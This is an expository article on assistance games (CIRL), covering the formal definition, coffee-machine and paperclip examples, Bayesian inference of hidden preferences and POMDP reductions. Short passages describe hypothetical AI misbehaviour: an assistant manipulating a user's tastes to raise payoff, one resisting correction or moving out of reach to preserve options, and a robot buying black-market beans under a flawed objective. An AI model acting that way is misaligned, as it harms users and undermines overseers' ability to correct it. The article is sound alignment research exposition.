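# Assistance games: hidden human preferences and the shared payoff

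## The players, the hidden preference and the shared payoff

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who receive the same payoff, although only the person knows the preferences that determine it. The assistant starts with a rough idea of what people tend to want and has to work out the rest from what this person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title, usually shortened to CIRL, but later researchers mostly call it an "assistance game".

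Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what its users want when nobody can write that down correctly. One of their examples, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward whenever it cleans up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

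### A person and a coffee machine

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), repeatedly uses the example of a coffee-making robot without information about its owner's tastes. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to build the whole model. The owner likes either espresso or milky coffee. The right drink gives her a payoff of 10 and the wrong one gives her 0. Seven in ten customers prefer milky coffee, and the robot's designers know this. The robot has a single unlabelled button, and pressing it reduces her payoff by 1 because she has to get out of her chair.

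The *state* is everything about the world that matters for what happens next, such as how many beans remain. An *action* is a move a player can make, such as pressing, not pressing or brewing a particular drink. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation the player might face. The *prior* is the probability a player assigns before seeing any evidence, here 70% milk and 30% espresso. Her taste is *private information* because she observes it and the machine does not. *Discounting* makes later payoffs count for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a good cup counts for 10 today, 9 tomorrow and 8.1 the day after, and a good cup every day forever adds up to 100.

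A machine that knew her taste would face a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single decision-maker sees the state and acts, and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action. The decision-maker collects a payoff at each step and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total. Hadfield-Menell splits this model into an environment, which covers the physical world, and a utility model, which covers the goal. With unlimited data a machine can learn the environment, such as how water boils. It can't learn the goal, such as whether she takes milk, unless it also assumes something about how goals show up in behaviour.

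If the owner's taste is hidden from the machine, the problem can be modelled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker receives observations about the hidden part of the state and acts on the probabilities they support. A POMDP would be enough for the coffee machine if the owner pressed the button by some fixed rule. But observations in a POMDP depend only on the state of the world, and Hadfield-Menell points out that a sensible owner also considers the machine's current beliefs. She has no reason to get up and press a button to signal a taste the machine has already inferred. The model therefore needs to include her as a second decision-maker.

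In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several players act, each on its own observations, and all receive the same payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example with two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, both should follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, the best they can do is ignore the signals and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. A planner who saw both signals would have an expected score of 6 in either case. The rescuers have the same interests, but because neither sees the other's signal, they lose about a tenth of the planner's score under the smaller penalty and all of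 it under the larger one.

### The 2016 definition

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP with a particular kind of private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as the tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, a list of the components that together specify the game. The superscripts H and A stand for human and assistant.

| Ingredient | Meaning | At the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Beans, water and milk remaining |
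| Aᴴ, Aᴬ | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | Press or don't press; brew espresso or milky coffee |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Each cup uses up some beans |
| Θ | The possible values of the preference parameter θ | Espresso, milk |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) | The payoff that both players receive | 10 for the right drink, less 1 for a press |
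| P₀ | The prior over the starting state and θ | 70% milk, 30% espresso |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

The game begins with a draw from P₀, which game theorists call a move by nature. This draw sets the starting state and θ, which stays the same throughout the game. The human sees θ but the assistant does not. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then observe each other's action, and both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ). The world moves to its next state according to T.

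The payoff counts towards the assistant's total, but the assistant doesn't observe it. Its policy takes only past states and actions as inputs. If it could see the payoff, it could learn the human's taste by serving one espresso. The human's policy takes the same history plus θ.

If the owner never touches the button, the machine can do no better than make milky coffee every day, for an expected total of 70. If the two instead follow a convention in which she presses on the first morning only if she likes espresso, the machine learns her preference whether or not she presses. The first cup is still a guess, worth 7 on average, because the two act simultaneously. Every later cup is right, which adds 90, and three times in ten the press subtracts 1. The expected total is 96.7, the most this game allows.

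Other versions change the order of play. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, and the assistant sees the human's action before choosing its own. The first cup would then be right too, and the total would rise to 99.7. Both versions assume that the human knows the prior as well as the assistant does, so she can work out what the assistant believes at any moment. The convention above depends on this assumption, because a milk drinker can stay seated when she knows the machine expects milk, but few owners of real machines know what their machines expect.

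### Serving a preference without copying it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine should learn what its owner wants without coming to want the same thing for itself. In their example, a robot can easily infer from people's behaviour, especially in the morning, that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee itself.

An assistant that copied the human's preference for an espresso would try to get one for itself. The payoff function avoids this by scoring outcomes by their value to the human. If θ is espresso, a state in which she has an espresso is worth 10 to both players, and a state in which the machine has kept it is worth nothing to either. An assistant that copied preferences would also acquire new aims with every new piece of evidence, whereas one that maximises her payoff keeps the same aim as it learns and changes only its belief about which θ is true.

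### Hidden preferences and a hidden world

The phrase "partially observable" is ambiguous here. It can mean that the assistant cannot observe θ, which is true in every assistance game, or that the players cannot observe the full state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call CIRL a game of partial information because the assistant cannot observe θ, even though both players observe the full state of the world.

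In some assistance games, the state of the world is partly hidden too. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this larger class, known as POAGs, in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Their tuple adds a set of possible observations for each player, Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ, and a rule O that gives the probability of each pair of observations after each step. Suppose the milk has gone sour, and the machine detects this through a sensor in the tank while the owner sees only a closed lid. The machine then has information about the milk that the owner lacks, while she still has information about her own taste that it lacks. Emmons and colleagues note that an earlier definition by Shah and colleagues (2020) allowed for partial observability, but that past analyses had assumed both players could see the full state of the world.

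A robot can also be uncertain about the state of the world without being uncertain about what the human wants. For example, a delivery robot may know exactly what its owner wants but be unable to see round corners. An ordinary POMDP describes this case well enough.

The distinction also affects how hard the game is to solve. Finding the best pair of policies in a POAG is as hard as in a two-player Dec-POMDP, which is usually intractable for realistic problems. When the state of the world is observable and only θ is hidden, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, which is still difficult to solve but easier than a Dec-POMDP.

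### The best pair and a poor equilibrium

"Optimal" has more than one meaning when there are two decision-makers. A *best response* is a policy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other player's policy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. An *optimal policy pair* has the highest expected payoff of all possible pairs.

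In a common-payoff game, every optimal pair of strategies is an equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing strategy alone, the change would raise the payoff of both, so the pair would not be optimal. But an equilibrium need not be optimal, as Garrido-Merchán proves with a two-by-two game. A version at the coffee machine, with her taste already known, might look like this. Each cell shows the payoff that both players receive.

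| | Machine brews | Machine stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| **She sets out a cup** | 10 | −5 |
| **She sets out no cup** | −5 | 0 |

If the person sets out a cup and the machine brews, she gets her coffee and the shared payoff is 10. If only one of them acts, either coffee spills on the counter or she waits beside an empty cup, and the payoff is −5. If neither acts, the payoff is 0. Never setting out a cup and never brewing are best responses to each other, because either player would lower the payoff from 0 to −5 by changing policy alone. This pair of policies is therefore an equilibrium, even though it produces no coffee. It would remain one if the payoff for coffee rose from 10 to 1,000, so the gap between this equilibrium and the best outcome can be arbitrarily large.

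The players' interests never conflict in this table, but the risk of acting alone is enough to keep them in the poor equilibrium. Setting out a cup is worthwhile only if she thinks the machine is more than 25% likely to brew. If the penalty for a mishap were 100 instead of 5, she would need to be almost 48% sure.

Two players can fail together even if each has learned a strategy that works well with another partner. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. One training run settles on "always send 0" and another on "always send 1", and both get a perfect score. But an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. The same can happen with the coffee machine. If the owner presses the button for milk while the machine takes a press to mean espresso, and neither ever adapts, every cup after the first is wrong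 and the total payoff falls from 96.7 to 6.3. Ignoring the button would have given them 70.

For this reason Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing an optimal policy pair from "solving" the game. The optimal pair is the best the human and the assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human observed θ. People do not generally coordinate with an assistant in this way, so a working assistant also has to handle uncertainty about the human's strategy. The 2016 paper left the choice among several optimal pairs to future work.

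### Where the model came from

The oldest part comes from economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) wanted a scientific treatment of organisations and began with an especially simple kind he called a team. Radner and Marschak (1955) continued the work in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper that was published in 1962. In an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. He places the theory between individual decision-making and the theory of games. His definition fits an assistance game almost word for word, with the common prior serving as the common beliefs. Formally, θ is just another piece of information that one team member has and the other lacks. Assistance games are distinctive because this information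 concerns the team's own goal.

In computer science, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) modelled help as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the user's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named this class of problems hidden-goal MDPs. The fullest account is a 2014 journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. There the hidden goal might be the dish a cook has in mind or the folder a computer user is trying to reach. User and assistant take turns, and the assistant sees the world and the user's actions and may choose to do nothing. All rewards are counted from the user's point of view, so the user and assistant already share a payoff.

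The hidden-goal tuple includes the user's policy as a fixed element, like the transition probabilities. The policy need not be good, but it cannot respond to the assistant's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human a player who chooses her policy jointly with the assistant's. They regard this as the crucial step because a user whose behaviour is fixed has no reason to teach the assistant.

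CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while IRL, as Ng and Russell defined it in 2000, starts from measurements of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that the behaviour optimises. The IRL learner only observes, and it assumes that the person acts well, or nearly so, as if she were alone. In CIRL, which adds "cooperative" to the name, both parties act, and the person may change what she does because the assistant is learning from her.

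The vocabulary has since settled, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats assistance games and CIRL as one framework, in which the assistant tries to serve a human principal with private preferences.

### Principals and agents

The term "principal" comes from economics, where it usually implies a conflict of interest. In the principal–agent problem, a principal, such as an employer, needs an agent, such as an employee, to act on her behalf. The agent has his own desires, and often information that the principal lacks, so the principal designs incentives for him. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of architects, whose fee schedules should give them some interest in holding down construction costs. A team whose members fully share the same interests doesn't need designed incentives. Pratt and Zeckhauser write that such members have "an automatic incentive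 to co-operate", within the limits on sharing information.

An assistance game is a team game, in which the players share one payoff. The coffee machine needs no bonus for making a good espresso, because it shares its user's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely from the gap in information, because if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine. An employer can't program a reward function into an employee.

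That argument assumes that a machine will pursue whatever payoff its designers write down, and it applies only to a designer who leaves θ open. The 2021 thesis keeps the economists' terms in its title because designers more often give a machine a fixed and incomplete objective, so its aim differs from theirs. In one of its examples, the owner gives her coffee robot a ranking of drinks to optimise. The robot starts buying beans on the black market, from producers who wreck the environment, to free up money for fancy brewing equipment.

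## How the assistant tracks preferences it cannot see

The coffee machine could learn its owner's taste in one morning because they had agreed beforehand what a button press would mean. Most assistants have no such agreement with the people they help, so they have to treat behaviour as evidence that may mislead. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and observes the human's action. Its model of the human gives the probability of that action under each value of θ, and the assistant uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with the prior into a new belief. It acts on this belief, then updates it again after the human's next action.

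### From a choice to a belief

Suppose the machine has just arrived in a new home and sees what its owner orders at a café. Its prior is 50% that she prefers espresso and 50% that she prefers milky coffee. The drink she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0.

If she always ordered the drink she liked, one order would settle the matter. But people get distracted or misread the menu. A common way to allow for this is to model a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better actions more often but not always:

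P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s for someone with preference θ, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) explain in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* that she acts at random when β = 0 and always takes the best action as β goes to infinity. They note that economists and cognitive scientists use the same formula.

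With β = 1, an espresso lover orders espresso with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 73%, and milky coffee with probability 27%. For a milk lover, these probabilities are swapped. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each taste by the probability of the order under that taste, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If she orders espresso, the products are 0.5 × 0.73 for espresso and 0.5 × 0.27 for milk, so the machine's belief in espresso rises from 50% to 73%. A second espresso raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If her second order is a milky coffee instead, the belief falls back to 50%.

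These figures depend on β as much as on the orders.

| Assumed β | Belief in espresso after one espresso | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

After seeing the same two coffee orders, the machine may be undecided or almost certain about the person's preference, depending on the value of β it assumes. Orders alone can't fully settle which value is right, because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value between the options. A careless person with a strong preference can therefore choose exactly like a careful person with a weak one.

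A higher β makes each choice count for more, but it doesn't always help the assistant learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. They varied how close to optimal the robot assumed her to be and measured its regret, the reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. The robot learns nothing from her route if it assumes she acts at random. If it assumes she is nearly perfect, it can't distinguish between the many values of θ that lead to the same best route.

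The human model also has to specify what the person is trying to do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that knows it may travel on pavement and wants to find out whether it may travel on grass. It watches someone take the pavement. If she is just trying to reach her destination, she would have been equally likely to use either surface had grass been allowed. A robot that initially saw a 50% chance that grass was forbidden should then raise it to two in three. But if she is trying to teach the robot, she would have used the grass to show that it was allowed, so the robot should conclude that grass is certainly forbidden.

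What an action means therefore depends on what the human would have done with a different taste. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* states formally that the change in the assistant's belief depends on the human's entire policy, not only on the action she took. For example, pressing a button indicates a taste for espresso only if milk lovers would not press it.

The assistant's behaviour also affects what it can learn, because it changes which choices the human has. A coffee machine that only offers espresso, for example, will learn nothing about whether its user likes milk. In a maze example from Kleine Büning and colleagues, a human walks towards a target that the assistant doesn't know, and the assistant can unlock doors. Her route with one set of doors open may reveal something about the target that her route with another set open would not, so the assistant can choose which doors to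 unlock partly for what it will learn. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the assistant can learn the payoff function efficiently when its policy has enough influence over how the world changes.

### Acting on a belief

The simplest case is an assistant that will get no more evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should average the payoff function over its belief about the person's preferences and maximise the result. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. It watches the person make two items, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

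Suppose the robot assumes that she makes two staples whenever θ is below a third, and then sees her do so. Its belief is now spread evenly between 0 and a third, with an average of a sixth. Ninety staples have an expected value of 90 × 5/6, or 75, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples. If she had made one of each and the robot had concluded that θ was in the middle third, the average would be a half. Ninety of either item would then have an expected value of 45, so the mixed batch, still worth 50, would be the better choice.

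An assistant that can expect more evidence has a harder problem, because it has to consider what it will know later as well as what it knows now. The standard model for this kind of planning is a POMDP. There are two ways to turn an assistance game into a POMDP, depending on whether the human's policy is given or still to be chosen.

### When the human's policy is fixed

If the human follows a fixed policy, the assistant can treat her as part of its environment. The unknown θ becomes an unobserved part of the state, and the human's behaviour becomes part of the rules for how the state changes. Rohin Shah, lead author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), describes this reduction in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

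In the new problem, a state is a pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but not θ, and θ never changes. At each step the human's policy, πᴴ, produces her action with probability πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), and the world then moves as it did in the game. The chance of reaching a new state s′ after the assistant's action aᴬ is

T′(s′, θ | s, θ, aᴬ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ)

where the sum runs over the human's possible actions. The assistant also observes which action she took. Every assistant policy now produces the same sequences of events, with the same probabilities and payoffs, as it would in the original game. A policy that is best in the POMDP is therefore the assistant's best response to this human. If her behaviour depends on things she remembers, the state has to include her memory as well.

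The café example illustrates most of this reduction. The owner chooses orders by the Boltzmann formula regardless of what the machine does, and the machine's changing percentages are its beliefs about the hidden part of the state.

### When both policies are still to be chosen

The first reduction finds the best assistant for a given human. Finding the optimal pair of policies also means choosing the human's policy, and she has information the assistant lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve this with a construction that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013 for decentralised control problems. It replaces the two players with one fictitious decision-maker, called the coordinator.

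The coordinator sees only what both players see, which in an assistance game is the state of the world and all past actions. Since it can't see θ, the human's preferences, it can't tell her which single action suits them. Instead, it gives her a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, and she looks up her own. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator just gives it an action.

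The coffee machine example from the previous section has a 70% chance of milk, a payoff of 10 for the right drink and a penalty of 1 for a press. On the first morning, the coordinator can choose from four rules for the owner. The machine should make milky coffee that morning under any of them, because it has to act before it learns anything. If the players do as well as possible from the second morning on, the totals are as follows.

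| Rule for the owner on the first morning | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Press only if you like espresso | 96.7 |
| Press only if you like milk | 96.3 |
| Stay seated whatever you like | 94.0 |
| Press whatever you like | 93.0 |

The first two rules reveal her taste, but under the first, the less common type of customer has to get up. The last two reveal nothing and delay learning her taste by a day. After she acts, the coordinator eliminates every taste for which the rule prescribed a different action, then chooses the next pair of rules.

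The coordinator can copy any pair of policies the two players might use by listing what the human's policy would do for each θ. The players can also carry out any of the coordinator's plans without its help, because they both see everything it sees and can work out its next instruction themselves. The best total payoff is therefore the same in both problems, but the coordinator's problem has only one decision-maker.

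### Why one belief is enough

In a general Dec-POMDP, the problem stays large even with this construction. Each player's rule has to cover everything that player might have privately observed, so the coordinator's hidden state includes both players' private histories. If the two rescuers from the previous section each heard a new signal every minute, each would have one of 1,024 possible histories after ten minutes. There would be more than a million possible combinations of the two histories, and that number would quadruple with each additional minute.

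In an assistance game with an observable world, the human's only private information is her preferences, θ, which she learns at the start. The hidden state space therefore has just |S| × |Θ| members, the number of world states times the number of possible preferences. If a coffee machine has 100 possible states and its user has one of two possible tastes, the space has 200 members, and this number doesn't grow over time.

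Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that there is always an optimal policy pair that depends only on the current state s and the assistant's belief about θ. Statisticians call the belief a *sufficient statistic* because it keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision. This is possible because all future events and payoffs depend on s and θ. Both players know s, and the belief gives the probabilities of θ, so two histories that end in the same state and the same belief offer the same prospects. In the café example with β = 1, the orders espresso, milk, espresso leave the machine's belief at 73%, the same as a single espresso would, so the machine doesn't need to store the orders once it has the percentage.

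General Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and the known algorithms for them take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. The reduction to a POMDP removes one of those exponentials. The POMDP is still hard to solve, since POMDPs are PSPACE-hard in general and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PSPACE-hard problems. The coordinator also has many more actions to consider than either player. With two human actions and ten possible tastes, there are 1,024 rules for the human at each step, and with thirty tastes there are more than a billion.

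The number of possible preferences can be enormous. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments used about ten values of θ or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. No computer could store a separate probability for each of those, so an assistant for a game of this size needs an approximate method.

### Helping before the preference is known

The alternative is to learn the payoff function first and optimise it afterwards. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by an alignment researcher, describes a "very naive sketch" of this kind of alignment strategy. Developers would collect a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI to maximise it.

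Shah calls this approach reward learning and describes it as two separate modules. One estimates what the person wants, possibly as a probability distribution, and the other acts to maximise the expected reward under that estimate. An assistant in an assistance game does both jobs at once, so it can plan to act now, learn something later and then act on what it has learned.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and out of reach. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A reward learner cannot represent this plan because its second module cannot ask questions.

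Suppose the three fillings are equally likely to be the one Alice wants. The right pie has a payoff of 10, a wrong one has a payoff of 0, and each hour she waits after getting home subtracts 2. She gets home in an hour. The crust takes an hour to make, and the filling and baking take another. The assistant's pie is ready an hour after she arrives, for a payoff of 8. A robot that waits to learn her preference before starting finishes an hour later, for a payoff of 6. A robot that guesses without asking finishes at the same time as the assistant but is right only one time in three, so its expected payoff is 10/3 − 2, or about 1.3.

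Shah claims a second advantage, which is that an assistant asks only questions that bear on its plans. A new household robot designed to learn the whole payoff function might sensibly ask its owner when she likes to have dinner. It might also ask what colour she would paint the house and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three questions concern her preferences, and the robot can tell that the last one is a waste of her time only by predicting what is likely to happen.

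In the café example, suppose the machine has to serve one cup and can first ask the owner which drink she prefers, but the interruption lowers the score by 0.1. If the machine is 73% sure of her preference, it expects to score 0.73 without asking and 1 with her answer, before the penalty, so asking is worth 0.27. At 88%, asking is worth 0.12, still slightly more than the penalty. At 95%, it is worth only 0.05, so the machine should make the drink without asking. If the milk has run out and the machine can only make espresso, her answer is worth nothing, however sure the machine is.

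The ability to skip irrelevant questions is less exclusive to assistance games than the first advantage. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) describes a reward learner that also skips them. Its algorithm tries to identify the true reward function, but does not try to distinguish between functions that lead to the same behaviour, because they are equivalent for practical purposes. The designer of such a learner has to choose how to measure equivalence, whereas in an assistance game the shared payoff determines the value of a question.

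The third advantage Shah describes is that an assistant can learn from people while they go about their day. If someone starts getting out the ingredients for a pie, the assistant can fetch the mixing bowl. A typical inverse reinforcement learner would watch her make the whole pie and help only with the next one.

An assistance game is equivalent to reward learning in one case, when the human only communicates during a first phase and the assistant only acts, without further information, during a second. The paperclip robot was in this position when it acted on its average. According to Shah, alternating between the phases, say ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't recover the benefits of an assistance game, because neither module takes the other into account when planning.

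The pie crust is valuable because it leaves all three fillings possible. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version of this point. In their game the human does nothing until some random moment, when she reveals her entire payoff function. The assistant then optimises it, so the only open question is how to behave before that moment. If she has the same probability p of revealing it at every step, the assistant should act as if each state s were worth

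R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

The first expectation is the state's average immediate payoff under the prior. The second is the average, over possible payoff functions, of the highest total payoff the assistant could achieve from that state once it knew the true function. The assistant discounts future values of R′ by (1 − p)γ. When p is close to 0, the assistant should choose whatever is good on average. As p rises, keeping its options open matters more.

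One of their examples is an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and can wait within reach of many likely customers. Suppose one spot brings in an average of 1 per step from small errands, and a journey from there is worth 20 on average once the driver knows the destination. A more central spot brings in nothing during the wait, but a journey from there is worth 30. If p is the chance of a call at each step, the formula gives (1 − p) + 20p for the first spot and 30p for the second. The driver should wait in the centre if p is greater than 1/11.

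Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant can go too far in preserving its own options. If it shares its surroundings with people, it might stop them from correcting it, or move so far away that they can't easily reach it. Their theorem avoids this because the human's message arrives whatever the assistant does.

Planning and learning together also takes far more computation than doing them in separate stages. Shah says his paper compares ideal assistants and does not address how to build them. A designer who separates the two stages gives up some payoff but gets a problem that computers can solve more often.

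### People who are still learning their tastes

Everything so far assumes that the human knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, called arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards, and has to learn which one pays best while playing. Here, a robot helps a human who learns from the rewards. The robot sees which arms she chooses but not the rewards. The retrospective *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* calls this probably the simplest assistance game in which the human is still learning about her own rewards.

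Suppose the owner in the café example has never drunk coffee before and tries each drink twice, starting with espresso. A machine that assumes she knows her taste, with β = 1, will assign an 88% probability to her liking espresso after two orders, even though she is only sampling. Two milky coffees then bring the probability back to 50%. On the fifth day she orders the drink she liked better, and the machine assigns a 73% probability to her preferring it. With the right model of her behavior, it would have ignored the first four orders and learned almost everything from the fifth.

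The assistant can still use the first reduction if it knows how she learns, but the hidden state has to include what she has experienced so far. The assistant has to estimate what she believes as well as θ. The coordinator's problem also grows because she gathers new private information with every cup, so the count of |S| × |Θ| no longer holds.

Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that the human and robot can still do very well if the human uses her choices only to signal the rewards she has seen. Such codes can achieve optimal learning, but they can also perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her choices differently from how she encodes them. For example, she might order espresso to signal that yesterday's milky coffee was good, and a robot that takes her literally would start serving espresso.

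### Preferences that change

The standard definition also keeps θ constant throughout the game. With β = 1, a machine that has seen ten orders of milky coffee needs ten espresso orders just to return to 50%, even if the owner's taste changed overnight. This is easy to fix if the assistant knows how often tastes change. If the owner has a 10% chance each night of switching between the two drinks, an 88% belief that she prefers espresso should fall to 80% by morning, before she has ordered anything. Old evidence gradually counts for less, so the machine adapts to a new taste much sooner.

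In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a human and an assistant play many rounds, and θ can differ from one round to the next. The paper measures performance by *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint policies in hindsight would have earned. Those policies map each θ to a pair of actions, so the benchmark adapts to what the human wants in each round.

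Preference changes that the assistant causes raise a harder problem. Turner and colleagues mention recommender systems that maximise app usage and may make their users addicted. The shared payoff doesn't rule out similar behaviour. Suppose a machine always has espresso but runs out of milk every other day, so an espresso lover gets a payoff of 1 a day and a milk lover gets only a half on average. Suppose ten days of nothing but espresso would turn a milk lover into an espresso lover. At a discount factor of 0.99, respecting a milk lover's taste is worth 50 in total, while ten days of drinks she dislikes, followed by espresso she now enjoys, are worth about 90. If the payoff counts each cup by the taste she has when she drinks it, the optimal assistant will convert her.

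The designer could instead score every cup by the taste she had at the start. The assistant would then have no reason to change her taste, but it would keep serving milk even if she came to prefer espresso on her own. Bayes' rule can't settle the choice between these two payoffs, because even an assistant that knew her taste on every day of her life would need to be told which day's taste to serve.

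## What a shared payoff makes each side do

An assistance game gives both players the same payoff. The definition doesn't require the human to teach, or the assistant to learn or accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared payoff is enough to make teaching and learning worthwhile, because both players score more when the assistant knows what the human wants. An assistant that is unsure what the human wants also has a reason to let her stop it.

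### Teaching with paperclips and staples

In the office-supplies game from the previous section, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with a uniform prior over θ. She makes two items, and the assistant then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The shared payoff is the value of everything they make.

If she ignores the assistant and makes whatever is worth most, she makes two paperclips when θ is above a half and two staples when it is below. She would be equally happy with one of each only if θ were exactly a half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour an expert demonstration, and inverse reinforcement learning assumes it.

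If she makes two paperclips, an assistant that expects an expert infers that θ is between a half and 1, with an average of three quarters. Ninety paperclips then have an expected value of 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes paperclips. By the same reasoning, if she makes two staples, it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is a half and makes the mixed batch. Her own items are worth 1.5 on average, so the expected total is 69. If the assistant ignored her, it could do no better than the mixed batch, for an expected total of 51.5, so its only incentive to learn is the additional 17.5.

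Now suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more than paperclips.

| She makes | Value of her items | The assistant makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

If the person made two staples, as an expert would, the assistant would wrongly conclude that she had little use for paperclips. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

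The same comparison shows when she should teach. If θ is above a half, two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 2θ + 90θ, or 92θ. One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 1 + 50, or 51, whatever θ is. The two options are worth the same when θ is 51/92, or about 0.554. The game is symmetrical, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.446, and 51/92.

The assistant has no reason to change its responses when she adopts this policy. If she makes two paperclips, θ is now between 51/92 and 1, so 90 paperclips are still the best reply. If she makes one of each, θ still averages a half, so the best reply to that is also unchanged. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. She makes one of each 10/92 of the time, which contributes 51 × 10/92, or 5.54, to the expected payoff. The other cases contribute 63.73, for a total of about 69.27.

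That is only 0.27 more than the expert's 69, because she departs from expert behaviour in just 11% of cases, where the average gain is 2.5. Observing θ directly would raise the total only to 69.28, so the assistant can learn almost everything it needs to know from her three possible actions.

She also stops teaching when it would lower the shared payoff. If θ is 0.555, the assistant's best batch is the mixed one, worth 50 against 49.95 for 90 paperclips. To get the mixed batch, she would have to make one of each, which would lower the value of her own items by 0.11. She makes two paperclips instead and accepts a batch worth 0.05 less. If her payoff depended on how accurate the assistant's belief was, she might have chosen differently.

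### Simulated teachers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in the grid-navigation task described earlier, where the robot navigates alone from a random starting point after the person's demonstration. Each map had 3 or 10 features. The robot was given their locations but not how much the person valued or disliked each one. The researchers sampled 500 sets of values and simulated two demonstrations for each.

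The expert demonstration collected as much reward as possible, while the instructive one balanced reward against information. To plan the instructive path, the simulated person worked out which features the robot would expect someone with her preferences to visit on average, then looked for a single path that resembled this average without giving up too much reward. On one map with two valuable areas, the expert path went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the instructive path visited both.

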